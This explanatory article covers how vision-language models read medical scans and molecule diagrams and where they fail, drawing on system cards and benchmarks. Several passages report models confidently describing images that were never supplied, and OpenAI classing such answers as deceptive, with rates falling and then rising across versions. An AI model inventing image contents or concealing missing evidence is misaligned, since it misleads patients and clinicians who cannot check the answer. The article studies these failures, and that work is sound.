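# Hallucination and misreading in vision-language models on medical images and chemical diagrams

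## How a vision-language model reads a scan or a molecule

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude and Google's medical model MedGemma are all VLMs. A user might ask one about a chest X-ray, a slice from a CT scan (computed tomography, which builds cross-sections of the body from X-rays) or a drawing of a molecule in a chemistry paper. With any of these, the model can give a fluent, specific answer that the image does not support.

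Misreading a single mark can cause a serious error in both scans and drawn molecules. The letter "L" near the edge of an X-ray shows which side of the body a shadow is on, and one extra line between two atoms makes a different substance. Each mark takes up a tiny share of the image, and an answer that gets it wrong is just as fluent as a correct one.

### From image file to answer

Companies disclose only part of how their commercial models encode images. *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the image encoder of GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Public knowledge comes from open models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen series, and from OpenAI's and Anthropic's developer guides.

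A scan has to be converted to an ordinary image before a vision-language model can process it. Hospitals store scans in files whose header can hold metadata such as the patient's identity, the side of the body and the real size of a pixel. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, the guide to sending images to Claude, the model accepts common formats such as JPEG and PNG and receives no metadata. OpenAI also tells developers that its models don't process original file names or metadata. If the side of the body is recorded only in the header, the model doesn't receive it.

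Brightness also needs converting. CT measures how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays, in Hounsfield units, where water is 0 and air about −1,000. The encoder in MedGemma 1.5 handles only 256 levels per colour channel, so Google's engineers map three ranges of the scale onto red, green and blue, according to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). Red spans −1,024 to 1,024, or eight units per level. Blue spans only 0 to 80, which makes fresh bleeding and the difference between grey and white matter in the brain easier to see. A screenshot from a hospital viewer captures only the range the viewer was showing, and everything outside that range appears solid black or white.

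The software then scales down any image that is too large. MedGemma 1.5 works at 896 × 896 pixels, so an X-ray of 2,688 pixels a side is reduced to one pixel for every nine. The commercial models allow larger images. OpenAI measures images in squares of 32 × 32 pixels, and GPT-6 Astra has a limit of 2,500 squares at the "high" detail setting. An image of 2,048 × 2,048 pixels needs 4,096 squares, so the software scales it down to 1,600 × 1,600. Astra's default setting normally keeps the original size. Claude models from version 4.7 on accept images up to 2,576 pixels on the long edge, and older ones accept up to 1,568. Anthropic warns that resizing can make text less legible.

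The choice of setting can determine whether a detail is lost. In OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, a 6,000 × 6,000 image on GPT-5.6 exceeds the limit at original size but fits at "high". That setting shrinks each side to roughly a quarter of its original length, so a bond that was three pixels wide becomes less than one pixel wide.

The remaining image goes into the vision encoder, which cuts it into small square patches. The encoder lists each patch's pixel values in a row and multiplies them by learned weights to produce a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a transformer, a network whose layers let every vector draw on all the others. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes each resulting vector as holding both local detail and some information about the whole picture. Engineers commonly train such encoders to match pictures with their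 captions. This rewards capturing what a picture is about more than details that captions rarely mention, such as which corner the "L" is in.

Gemma 3, on which MedGemma builds, turns an 896 × 896 pixel image into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patch vectors. It then compresses them further by averaging neighbouring vectors down to a 16 × 16 grid, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. The language model therefore receives 256 visual tokens, each representing a square of 56 × 56 pixels. A token is the unit a language model processes, which in text is a word or part of one. Qwen3-VL merges each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) also describes extra connections from three depths of the encoder to the first layers of the language model, which the designers added to preserve both low-level and high-level information.

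A CT study is a stack of slices, often hundreds. In training and evaluation, Google's team limited MedGemma 1.5 to 85 slices per query, or 21,760 visual tokens, and sampled longer stacks at equal intervals. A nodule that lies entirely between two sampled slices is missing from the model's input.

A small network between the encoder and the language model converts each visual vector to the length that the language model uses for words. The model then treats the image vectors like any other tokens in its context, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains for Qwen 2.5 VL. These visual tokens usually come before the question. In most current VLMs a token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the visual tokens are processed without any influence from the question, as Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused*. When the user asks about left and right, the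 model can give more weight to some visual tokens, but it cannot re-encode the corner of the X-ray in finer detail unless a separate tool crops the image and sends it in again.

The model writes its answer one token at a time. It uses everything in its context to compute a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the context and repeats. Once the answer contains the word "left", later words tend to be consistent with it. This basic loop has no separate step that checks the finished sentence against the image.

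### What there is to read on a scan

A scan mostly shows anatomy, but some of its most important information is text. Radiographers place an "L" or "R" in the frame to show which side of the patient's body is which (laterality). Printed text may give the date, the patient's position and the direction of the beam. The direction affects the reading because a heart looks larger when the beam enters from the front than from the back. Images from journals and teaching files often have arrows, which are useful only if the reader follows them to the tip. Measurements include units and a decimal point, and a reader who misses the decimal point in "4.2 mm" will report a 42 mm lesion, which has very different implications for the patient.

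Radiologists view a frontal chest X-ray as though the patient stood facing them, and a horizontal CT or MRI slice as though from the patient's feet. In both cases the right side of the image is usually the patient's left, so the heart appears mostly on the right of the image. A model may therefore name the wrong side of the patient if it writes "on the left" for a finding on the left of the image.

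An X-ray of someone with mirrored organs, a condition called situs inversus, looks much like an ordinary X-ray that was accidentally flipped. The side marker can distinguish them when the anatomy cannot. If the marker has shrunk to a smudge or been cropped off, there may be nothing else in the image to tell the two apart.

### What there is to read in a structural formula

A structural formula is closer to writing than to a photograph, and chemists leave most of the atoms out. One line represents a single bond, and two or three parallel lines represent a double or triple bond. Every unlabelled corner or free end of a line represents a carbon atom, with enough hydrogen atoms to bring its bonds to four. Other elements appear as symbols, such as O, N or Cl.

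Chemical diagrams use wedges to show depth. A solid wedge is a bond that points towards the reader, and a hashed wedge is one that points behind the page. Exchanging one for the other can turn a drawing into that of the mirror-image molecule, which may behave differently in the body. One form of carvone smells of spearmint, for example, while its mirror image smells of caraway. *ChemVA* (Rao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses this error, a wedge bond taken for a dashed one, as its example of a local mistake that changes a molecule's identity. OpenAI says its models may struggle with graphs and text in which line styles vary between solid, dashed and dotted. It does not mention molecules there, but a hashed wedge is a similar kind of mark.

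Some letters in a chemical diagram stand for groups of atoms rather than single elements. "Ph" is a phenyl group, a ring of six carbon atoms, not phosphorus (P). "Me" is a methyl group, a single carbon with its hydrogens. "R" is a placeholder for a group defined in the caption, a table or the surrounding text, and in a patent one drawing with several R-groups may cover thousands of compounds. If asked which molecule such a drawing shows, a model should answer that the picture alone is not enough to identify it.

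Software needs the structure in a form it can search and compare, usually SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule's atoms and bonds as one line of text. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, is written CCO, which means a carbon bonded to a carbon bonded to an oxygen, with the single bonds and hydrogens left implicit. In a drawing it is a short bent line with "OH" at one end. COC has the same atoms in another order and is dimethyl ether, a gas at room temperature. CC=O, with a double bond to the oxygen, is acetaldehyde. Parentheses enclose branches, matching digits close rings, and @ signs record what the wedges show. Ethanol can also be written OCC, starting from the other end, so programs convert strings to a standard ("canonical") form before comparing them. Converting a picture to such a machine-readable structure is called optical chemical structure recognition (OCSR).

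### Where the answer can go wrong

*Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) roughly divides the points where a VLM can fail into encoding the image, combining it with the text, and reasoning in language. This division also applies well to scans and molecules.

Encoding first loses information in the shrinking and pooling described above, and *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) finds a further loss in the connecting network. Molecules pose another difficulty. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *MolSight* that visual tokens mainly preserve which things are close together on the page, whereas a molecule is defined by which atoms share a bond. In a crowded drawing, two atoms can nearly touch without being bonded. If a bond is missing from the vectors, the language model can only guess at it, however much chemistry it has learned.

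Sometimes the visual detail reaches the model, but expectations from text override it. Nearly everyone has two kidneys, and nearly every report that mentions kidneys mentions two. Given a scan of someone with one kidney, a model may write "both kidneys appear normal" because that wording is common in reports. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) presents constructed cases in which a model answers questions about the visual evidence correctly but still gets the final answer wrong, influenced by the wording of the text. These cases show that this can happen, but because they were constructed, they cannot be used to estimate how often it does. Rewording the text also changes more than the expectation, so the errors may have other causes.

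Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, attribute models' reliance on text to how they are trained. Training penalises a model more when it gives the correct answer less probability. If the model uses both the question Q and the image V, the lowest possible average penalty is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty that remains about the answer A. A model that ignores the image can still reduce its average penalty to H(A | Q). The difference is I(A; V | Q), the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known.

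That difference can be small. Suppose that nine in ten training questions of the form "is there a fracture?" have the answer no. A model that ignores the image and always gives "no" a probability of 90% has an average penalty of about 0.47 bits. Perfect reading would reduce the penalty to zero, so using the image can lower it by at most 0.47 bits, compared with a full bit if the answers were evenly split. The penalty may therefore barely distinguish a model that ignores images from a good one, though this doesn't prove that training produces a model that ignores them. Ahmed and colleagues point to the language model's long earlier training on text as something that pushes it toward ignoring images, and experiments that withhold the image do find models answering from the question alone.

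A correct reading can also lead to a wrong conclusion. *MedHEval* (Chang, Kass-Hout and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of medical image questions, gives the example of a model that correctly describes lung consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces, but then offers asthma and pleural effusion as possible causes, when the reference answer is pulmonary oedema or lung cancer. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) uses everyday pictures to separate two versions of this fault. A model may recognise a moth but never have learned where it lives, or it may have learned this but fail to retrieve it when shown the picture. In the second case, naming the moth in the question corrects the answer.

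Nobody can tell from a model's answer alone which stage caused an error. "Both kidneys appear normal" might come from a blurred encoding of the image or from a habit of phrasing, and a sharper encoder would do little about the habit. Changing the prompt only partly helps to identify the cause. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) describes an experiment that tells the models to expect unusual anatomy, but cautions that this can reveal sensitivity to expectations without locating the stage at which the error arises.

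### Misreading, hallucination and mirage

A misreading is an error about something that is in the image, as when the side marker is an "R" and the model writes "left side". A hallucination is a statement about the image that the image does not support, such as a report of a nodule in a clear lung. A mirage is a confident description of an image that nobody supplied, as when a chest X-ray fails to upload and the model describes it anyway.

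The last term, "mirage," comes from Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026). *Mirage* distinguishes it from hallucination, in which a model adds unfounded details about a real input. In a mirage, the model imagines the input itself, and the rest of the conversation builds on it. The text alone looks the same as an answer about a real picture. This is a silent failure because the model answers confidently and gives no sign that the image evidence is missing or unusable.

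Other researchers define a mirage more broadly. Ahmed and colleagues also count answers to blank images and to real images of the wrong thing, such as another patient's scan. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) similarly counts any confident answer given without relevant visual evidence. *Mirage Probes* (2026) even applies the label to answers given with the right image present, by comparing them with what the same model writes without the image. It treats the label as a proxy, because the output alone cannot show whether the image influenced the answer. Mirage rates from these works are therefore not comparable with one another.

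Some papers use "hallucination" more broadly. Chang and colleagues use it for misinterpreting an image, applying wrong medical knowledge to a correctly read image, or disregarding the patient's history. Veikherman and colleagues use it for any answer that differs from the correct one. If a model calls a red traffic light green, its answer is a hallucination under their definition but a misreading under the narrower definition.

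## What developers report in their system cards

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's tests, limits and safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepted images, described errors in reading medical scans and drawings of molecules but gave no error rates. Later cards from OpenAI and Anthropic give rates, mostly for charts and other scientific figures.

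### What expert testers found in GPT-4V

OpenAI finished training GPT-4V in 2022 and released it widely in September 2023. Before the release, the company asked outside experts to look for failures (red teaming). The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) covers six areas they tested, including scientific ability and medical advice.

The scientific testers found that GPT-4V could pick out complex information from very specialised figures in research papers, but it occasionally merged labels that were close together. OpenAI's example is a diagram with the labels "multipotent hematopoietic stem cell (HSC)" and "self-renewing division", which the model could combine into an unrelated term. Such errors are hard to catch because a reader who checks the diagram will find all the words there.

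The model also missed characters and mathematical symbols, and it could fail to recognise where things were in an image or what the colours stood for. OpenAI does not connect these failures to molecules, but one small error can change which molecule a structural formula represents. If a model misses the "l" in "Cl", it reads a chlorine atom as a carbon.

GPT-4V misidentified drawings of fentanyl, carfentanil and cocaine molecules. Carfentanil is far more potent than fentanyl, but its drawing differs only by one extra group of atoms. The model occasionally identified toxic mushrooms correctly, but OpenAI concluded that it was unreliable and that people should not use it for high-risk tasks such as identifying dangerous compounds or foods.

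Testers with medical training used GPT-4V both as patients would and as professionals would. It sometimes answered a question about a scan correctly and sometimes got the same question wrong. OpenAI's main example is a laterality error, in which a model that does not apply the left-right convention for scans puts a finding on the wrong side of the body. OpenAI calls this very dangerous. It did not consider GPT-4V fit to perform "any medical function" or to replace professional advice, diagnosis or treatment.

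OpenAI sampled prompts from an early trial of the model with more than a thousand users and found requests for diagnoses, treatment recommendations and advice on taking medicines.

A second trial involved people who could not check the image themselves. Be My Eyes, which builds tools for blind and low-vision people, used GPT-4V to describe photos from their phones. By September 2023 the trial had 16,000 testers, who requested about 25,000 descriptions a day. One tester reported that the model had very confidently described a menu item that wasn't on the menu. Testers noticed fewer and milder errors as the trial went on, but OpenAI gives no counts. Be My Eyes still told users not to rely on the tool for reading prescriptions or checking ingredients for allergens. Most patients who upload a scan are in a similar position, because they can see the image but can't tell whether the description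 is right.

Expert probing of this kind can show that an error happens, but not how often. OpenAI's description would fit three misidentified drugs in three drawings as well as three in 300. Red teamers also look for failures on purpose, so even a full count of their attempts would not give the error rate in ordinary use. Without a rate for GPT-4V, nobody can calculate how much later models have improved on the same tasks.

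In the same system card, OpenAI measured how accurately GPT-4V identified people, recognised locations and solved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors. It also reported that the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice after additional training. The card lists no measured tests on scans or structural formulas.

The inconsistent answers also affect benchmark results. If a model reads a scan correctly in seven runs out of ten, a benchmark that runs the question once will record the answer as either right or wrong. The testers also found that the order of images could affect an answer. When they supplied several state flags and asked which state to move to, the model favoured the first flag. OpenAI's example involves only flags, but a similar effect could change the conclusion when a model compares a new scan with an older one, as radiologists routinely do.

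### Asking about charts that aren't there

For its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers, and asked its models the questions anyway. It classed 9% of the answers from gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, as deceptive, compared with 87% for o3, the previous reasoning model.

OpenAI defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. An answer that states a value from a missing chart can fit this definition, because it implies that the model had a chart to read. Asadi and colleagues would call the same answer a mirage. The score does not depend on whether the value is correct, so the 9% does not measure how well GPT-5 reads charts it receives.

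OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking for this situation by giving it tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were coding tasks without the necessary network access or hardware. In others, OpenAI disabled the search tool or made it return error codes. OpenAI also removed important content from users' requests. It illustrates the problem it wanted to fix with a question about an image that isn't available.

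The test therefore closely resembles the training. The fall from 87% to 9% is good evidence that the training worked when the image was absent and the question clearly needed one. It is much weaker evidence of how the model handles a scan that arrives as a black rectangle, an X-ray of the wrong patient or a molecule too small for its bonds to be visible. In these cases the model receives an image, so it has to determine whether that image is usable.

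Other results in the same card suggest that the gain was smaller on tasks less similar to the training. AbstentionBench, from Kirichenko and colleagues, tests whether a model declines questions it cannot properly answer, including those with missing details or false premises. The share of such questions that the model declined (recall) rose from 44% for o3 to 53% for gpt-5-thinking.

OpenAI also ran an automated monitor over the models' reasoning in conversations representative of real use. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. On an internal test set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it detected 84% of the deceptive conversations. The monitor covers many kinds of deception, so its results can't be compared directly with those of the missing-image test. Still, the flagged rate fell by roughly half from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, compared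 with almost nine-tenths on the missing-image test, the task that most resembled the training.

### The rate goes back up

The improvement did not last through the next versions. OpenAI repeated the missing-image test in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), which introduced GPT-5.2. This time it separated questions with strict instructions about the form of the answer, such as "Only output an integer", from more lenient ones. The rate rose from 34.3% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 88.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking on the strict questions, and from 34.1% to 54% on the lenient ones.

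These figures are not directly comparable with the 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI counted responses it classed as deceptive in the GPT-5 card, but in the GPT-5.2 card it describes the measure as whether the model attempts an answer. A response that said the chart was missing but still offered a guess might pass under the earlier description and fail under the later one, so some of the apparent rise between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 may come from the scoring. The comparison between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is safer because OpenAI reports both in the same table.

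OpenAI attributes the rise partly to conflicting instructions. A model told to output only an integer can't also say that the image is missing, and GPT-5.2 followed the format. This explains only some of the rise. GPT-5.1 answered just as often under strict instructions as under lenient ones, so a strict format does not by itself make a model answer. GPT-5.2's rate also rose by about 20 percentage points on the lenient questions, where the model could have mentioned the missing chart. OpenAI doesn't identify what caused that part of the rise.

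Strict formats are common when software rather than a person reads the answer. A hospital program might accept only "left" or "right", and a chemistry program might accept only a SMILES string. If the image fails to load, the model has no permitted way to report the problem, so the program stores an ordinary-looking answer with no sign of the failure. Developers could add "no image" to the permitted answers, though OpenAI's test does not show how much that would help.

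GPT-5.2 was better than GPT-5.1 at reading charts when the charts were present. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*, accuracy on CharXiv's reasoning questions with Python available rose from 80.3% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 88.7% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. A buyer who looked only at this score would not have seen that GPT-5.2 was also more likely than GPT-5.1 to answer when the charts were missing.

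OpenAI's overall measure of deception would not have revealed it either. The deception rate in real traffic fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, but an average can hide a severe problem that occurs only in rare situations. If one request in a thousand asks about an image that failed to upload, a rise in the failure rate on those requests from 34% to 89% increases the overall rate by only about 0.05 percentage points. A clinic with unreliable image uploads should care much more about the failure rate on those requests than about the average.

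OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) includes no score for missing images in its baseline safety evaluations, so it does not show whether the problem had improved. Its main comparison is with GPT-5.2 Thinking, because OpenAI released no GPT-5.3 Thinking. To estimate deception, OpenAI took recent conversations with identifying details removed, generated a new final reply with GPT-5.4 and labelled the results automatically. This method reflects what users ask, but it has the same difficulty with rare failures.

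In that card's tests on written health conversations, GPT-5.4 sought much less context than GPT-5.2. OpenAI says this made some answers more precise when the user had already given enough detail, but it lists poorer context-seeking when information may be missing as one of the model's main weaknesses. With scans, the equivalent weakness would be interpreting a single view without asking for the others, which OpenAI did not test here.

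OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes two tests for deceptive interactions with users. One uses coding tasks. The other gives the model a task that would normally require a web search, but makes the search tool unavailable, and OpenAI counts the final answers that don't acknowledge this. At the highest reasoning setting, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed ten times as often as Astra.

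Astra's search result is encouraging, and the problem is similar to the missing-image test. Astra may well have improved on both, but the search result alone can't establish that because the two failure rates have moved separately before. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the rate with broken browsing tools barely changed, from 9.4% to 9.1%, while the rate with missing images rose sharply.

### Anthropic's missing attachments

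Anthropic tests a wider range of missing inputs. The honesty chapter in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, has sections on human feedback, factual questions, multilingual factual questions and false premises. The later card for Claude Mythos Preview adds a section on "input hallucinations", cases in which the model misrepresents what it has been given, for example by inventing the contents of a missing file.

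*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an independent summary of that part of the card, describes two sets of 500 prompts. One set contains tasks, such as running code or querying a database, that need tools the model does not have. Prompts in the other set lack context because they refer to a missing attachment or contain an unfilled placeholder. An unfilled placeholder could occur in practice if a hospital program sent a prompt template without inserting the patient's scan or report.

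An attachment can be a document or a spreadsheet as well as an image, so the result does not show specifically how the model behaves when an X-ray is missing. A model might reliably notice a missing contract because it would have to quote the text, but still describe a missing chest X-ray because a normal chest X-ray report is easy to write from memory.

*Honesty & Hallucinations* gives Mythos Preview a non-hallucination rate of 84.8% in these tests. On 500 prompts, that would leave 76 answers with invented tools or content. But readers have questioned whether Anthropic reversed the labels on some of the card's honesty charts. If the labels are reversed here, the model would have invented something in 84.8% of its answers.

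The favourable reading is more plausible because *Overview*, another summary of the card, reports that Mythos Preview had the lowest hallucination rates and pushed back against false premises 80% of the time, more than any other model compared. A chart that presented those results as error rates would contradict this account. However, both summaries come from the same website rather than from Anthropic, so they do not independently confirm each other. The 84.8% is weaker evidence than the rates OpenAI published for its own models.

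### How well the models read scientific figures

Developers also test accuracy with the image present. Anthropic uses LAB-Bench FigQA, which asks questions about figures from biology papers. According to *Section 6*, a summary of the capabilities chapter in the Mythos Preview card, Mythos Preview scored 79.7% without tools, so about one answer in five was wrong. longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* gives 74.0% for Opus 4.6 and 78.6% for Opus 4.7.

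Small differences between such scores should be read cautiously, because Anthropic changed the test for the Mythos Preview card. It expanded the Python image tools, which affects the scores with tools. It also replaced the model that grades the answers, because the old one had made formatting errors, and let the grader see the tested model's reasoning. Anthropic reran earlier models under the new conditions, so comparisons within that card are fair, but a score from an older card may come from a different procedure.

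The Opus 4.7 results also suggest that models may get figures wrong in the later stages, when they combine the visual information with the question and reason about it. Opus 4.7 accepts larger images than Opus 4.6 does. The score on a visual acuity test from the security company XBOW rose from 54.5% for Opus 4.6 to 98.5% for Opus 4.7, according to longform.social, but the FigQA score rose by less than five points. If blurred detail caused most of the FigQA errors, that score should have risen more. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two models differ in other ways too.

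The Opus 4.6 card has sections on CharXiv Reasoning and on MMMU-Pro, a mix of university-level questions with pictures. CharXiv scores depend partly on a model's tools. With Python, a model can crop a chart, enlarge a crowded corner or measure a bar in pixels. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 scored 88.7% on CharXiv with Python, and the model may do worse without it.

A chart also has numbered axes and a colour legend, whereas the finding on a CT slice may be a faint change in grey with no label nearby. CharXiv and FigQA questions point the model to something in the figure, while a doctor may want to know whether a scan shows anything abnormal at all. A model could be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other.

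Molecules also leave less room for error than charts. A model can often answer a chart question correctly after misreading an unrelated label, but to write a molecule's SMILES string it has to get every atom and bond right. If it reads each of 30 bonds correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will read all 30 correctly only about 74% of the time. Chemistry benchmarks test this directly, and a chart score can't replace them.

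OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 include one test that combines images with expert laboratory knowledge. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, supplied 350 questions about problems in virology experiments. The median expert scored 22.1%, and every model OpenAI tested scored higher. OpenAI uses the test to judge biological risk, so it measures whether a model can solve the laboratory problem. A correct answer may depend more on knowing what usually goes wrong than on reading the picture, and the score does not show how much each contributed.

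### Vision and health scores that measure something else

OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra each have a section called "Vision", which reports how often the model responds safely to disallowed requests that combine text and images, such as requests for help with planning an attack. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored between 94.1% and 100% across six categories. These scores do not measure whether the model described the image correctly. A model could regularly report a tumour in the wrong lung and still score 100%, because that error breaks no content policy.

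OpenAI's health scores come mainly from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 text conversations between a chatbot and either members of the public or health professionals. A grader checks the model's reply against a list of criteria specific to each conversation. The test can show whether a model recognises an emergency that a user describes in words, but not whether it would see a collapsed lung on an X-ray.

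OpenAI reports that hallucinations in difficult health conversations fell eightfold between o3 and gpt-5-thinking. The figure comes from a part of HealthBench that at least two physicians validated. It is evidence of fewer false statements in written health advice, but it doesn't show that hallucinations about scans also fell.

HealthBench scores also depend on answer length. A longer reply has more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI now adjusts for this. On HealthBench Professional, a newer version based on clinicians' use of chatbots, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.2 with replies averaging 3,185 characters. OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, which lowers the score to 64.7. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 after the same adjustment. OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench figures on 22 September 2026 because it had set up the original evaluations wrongly, so Astra scores quoted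 before then may be out of date.

OpenAI's more general hallucination tests have a different limit, because they rely on checks that are poorly suited to private medical images. For GPT-5, a grading model with web access checked factual claims in replies to prompts typical of ChatGPT use. The share of claims with errors was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3. A web search can't confirm what a patient's private scan shows, though it can confirm the usual dose of a drug. For Astra, OpenAI used conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. This depends on users noticing the errors, and few patients would notice a false statement about their MRI.

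The medical warnings have changed along with the tests. In 2023, OpenAI judged GPT-4V unfit for medical functions because of what its testers had found. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI says the models do not replace a medical professional and are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The later warning is about intended use and contains no findings on how well the models read scans.

### The published results together

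Anthropic's newest Claude system cards put other abilities first. The *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 opens with gains in coding, computer use, long office tasks, and mathematical and scientific reasoning. The *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 opens with coding, knowledge work and problem-solving.

The vision, health, hallucination and deception sections of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card contain no accuracy test on scans or structural formulas. In the table below, only the expert probing of GPT-4V used such images, and it produced no error rate. Figures in brackets are for the comparison model.

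| Card or launch page | Test | Image type | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4V, 2023 | Expert probing | Scans, drawn molecules, scientific diagrams | None; examples only | Errors on all three |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, 2025 | CharXiv Missing Image | Charts, removed | Answers classed as deceptive | 9% (o3: 87%) |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.2, 2025 | CharXiv Missing Image, strict format | Charts, removed | Answers attempted | 88.8% (GPT-5.1: 34.3%) |
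| OpenAI, GPT-5.2, 2025 | CharXiv Missing Image, lenient format | Charts, removed | Answers attempted | 54% (GPT-5.1: 34.1%) |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 launch page | CharXiv Reasoning with Python | Charts, present | Accuracy | 88.7% (GPT-5.1: 80.3%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, from *Honesty & Hallucinations* | Input hallucinations | Missing attachments of any kind, missing tools | Answers without hallucination | 84.8%, on the favourable reading of the chart |
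| Claude Mythos Preview, from *Section 6* | LAB-Bench FigQA without tools | Biology figures | Accuracy | 79.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from longform.social | LAB-Bench FigQA | Biology figures | Accuracy | 78.6% (Opus 4.6: 74.0%) |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.2, 2025 | Image safety | Pictures in disallowed requests | Safe responses | 94.1% to 100% |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | HealthBench | None; text conversations | Criteria met, adjusted for length | 58.3 (GPT-5.6 Sol: 57.0) |

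## Tests on medical images with expert answers

The system cards give no error rates for scans, so most of the available rates come from university and hospital researchers. In the tests below, the model receives the correct, unaltered image, and researchers compare its answer with a reference based on the work of medical experts. The results depend heavily on how the researchers ask the question and count errors.

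### Scoring a report claim by claim

Researchers split a report into separate claims and check each one, because comparing its wording with that of a correct report is a poor way to tell whether it is right. Two correct reports on the same X-ray may share few words, and a single "no" reverses the meaning of "pneumothorax" (air trapped around a lung, which can make the lung collapse).

Suppose a radiologist reports three findings: fluid around the left lung (a pleural effusion), an enlarged heart and a broken rib. A model reports an effusion on the right, an enlarged heart and a pneumothorax, and says there is no fracture. A scorer that checks only which findings are present will accept the effusion and the enlarged heart, and mark the pneumothorax as a fabrication and the fracture as an omission. It must also compare locations to detect that the effusion is on the wrong side.

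Tests on chest X-rays usually use the 14 observations in CheXpert as their list of findings. Chang and colleagues use them for the report-writing part of MedHEval. They sampled 500 X-rays with their reports from MIMIC-CXR, a large research collection from a Boston hospital, and used GPT-4 to remove findings that came from the patient's history. After human checks, 490 pairs remained. The program CheXbert labels the 14 observations in the text, and the CHAIR score measures the hallucinations among them.

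CHAIR comes from research on captions for everyday photographs. It measures the fraction of the things mentioned in a description that are wrong. The model in the example would score one in three, because one of the three things it mentioned, the pneumothorax, was wrong. The missed fracture doesn't affect the score, so a model can improve its CHAIR score just by mentioning less.

A model's error rate looks much worse when counted per report than per finding. If a model misjudges each of 12 findings 10% of the time, and its errors are independent, 72% of its reports will contain at least one error.

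The reference labels have their own errors. They usually come from the radiologist's original report, because asking experts to reread thousands of images is expensive. A radiologist may leave out an old, harmless scar, and a model that mentions the scar is then marked as having fabricated it. The software that extracts labels from the report can also misread it.

Some researchers use a second model to score the output. *Detecting and Evaluating Medical Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) describes a judge model, MediHallDetector, that sorts errors in answers and reports into categories. Its developers trained only the language model and left the image encoder unchanged. Such a judge may learn to recognise typical hallucinations in text without becoming better at interpreting the scan.

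### Error rates on chest X-rays

Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, tested six models on 856 frontal chest X-rays of 220 patients from MIMIC-CXR. For each image, they used three separate questions to ask each model to describe all the findings, say whether a particular finding was present, and give a differential diagnosis, which is a list of conditions that could explain the image. The models gave 15,408 answers in total.

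Each error was assigned to one of eight categories and rated for severity from 1 to 3. Level 1 errors have no clinical effect, level 2 errors could lead to unnecessary follow-up, and level 3 errors could lead to the wrong treatment or a missed finding.

| Category | Meaning | Severity | Errors counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | A finding that is not in the reference | 1–3 | 22,560 |
| Omission | A reference finding that the answer leaves out | 1–3 | 13,542 |
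| Reasoning error | A wrong clinical inference | 2–3 | 2,921 |
| Severity distortion | A real finding described as too mild or too serious | 1–2 | 1,888 |
| Detail fabrication | Invented specific details | 1–3 | 1,311 |
| Spatial error | The wrong side or location | 2–3 | 1,299 |
| Template overfitting | Generic stock text | 1–2 | 1,218 |
| Self-contradiction | Statements that conflict with each other | 1–2 | 149 |

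Wang and Li call all of these errors hallucinations, including the omissions, which make up 30% of the total. An omission is a serious error, but it doesn't involve describing something that isn't in the image, so the overall rates are higher than they would be under the narrower definition of hallucination.

Spatial errors, including laterality errors, make up only 3% of the total. GPT-5.1 helped judge the other models' answers, so Wang and Li counted only fabrications and omissions for GPT-5.1, and the 3% is therefore probably an underestimate.

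The next table shows the percentage of answers with at least one error. The last column covers errors at severity level 3.

| Model | All answers | Description | Yes/no question | Differential diagnosis | Severe errors, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 61.9 | 79.1 | 27.6 | 79.1 | 36.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 67.1 | 81.7 | 20.9 | 98.8 | 74.7 |
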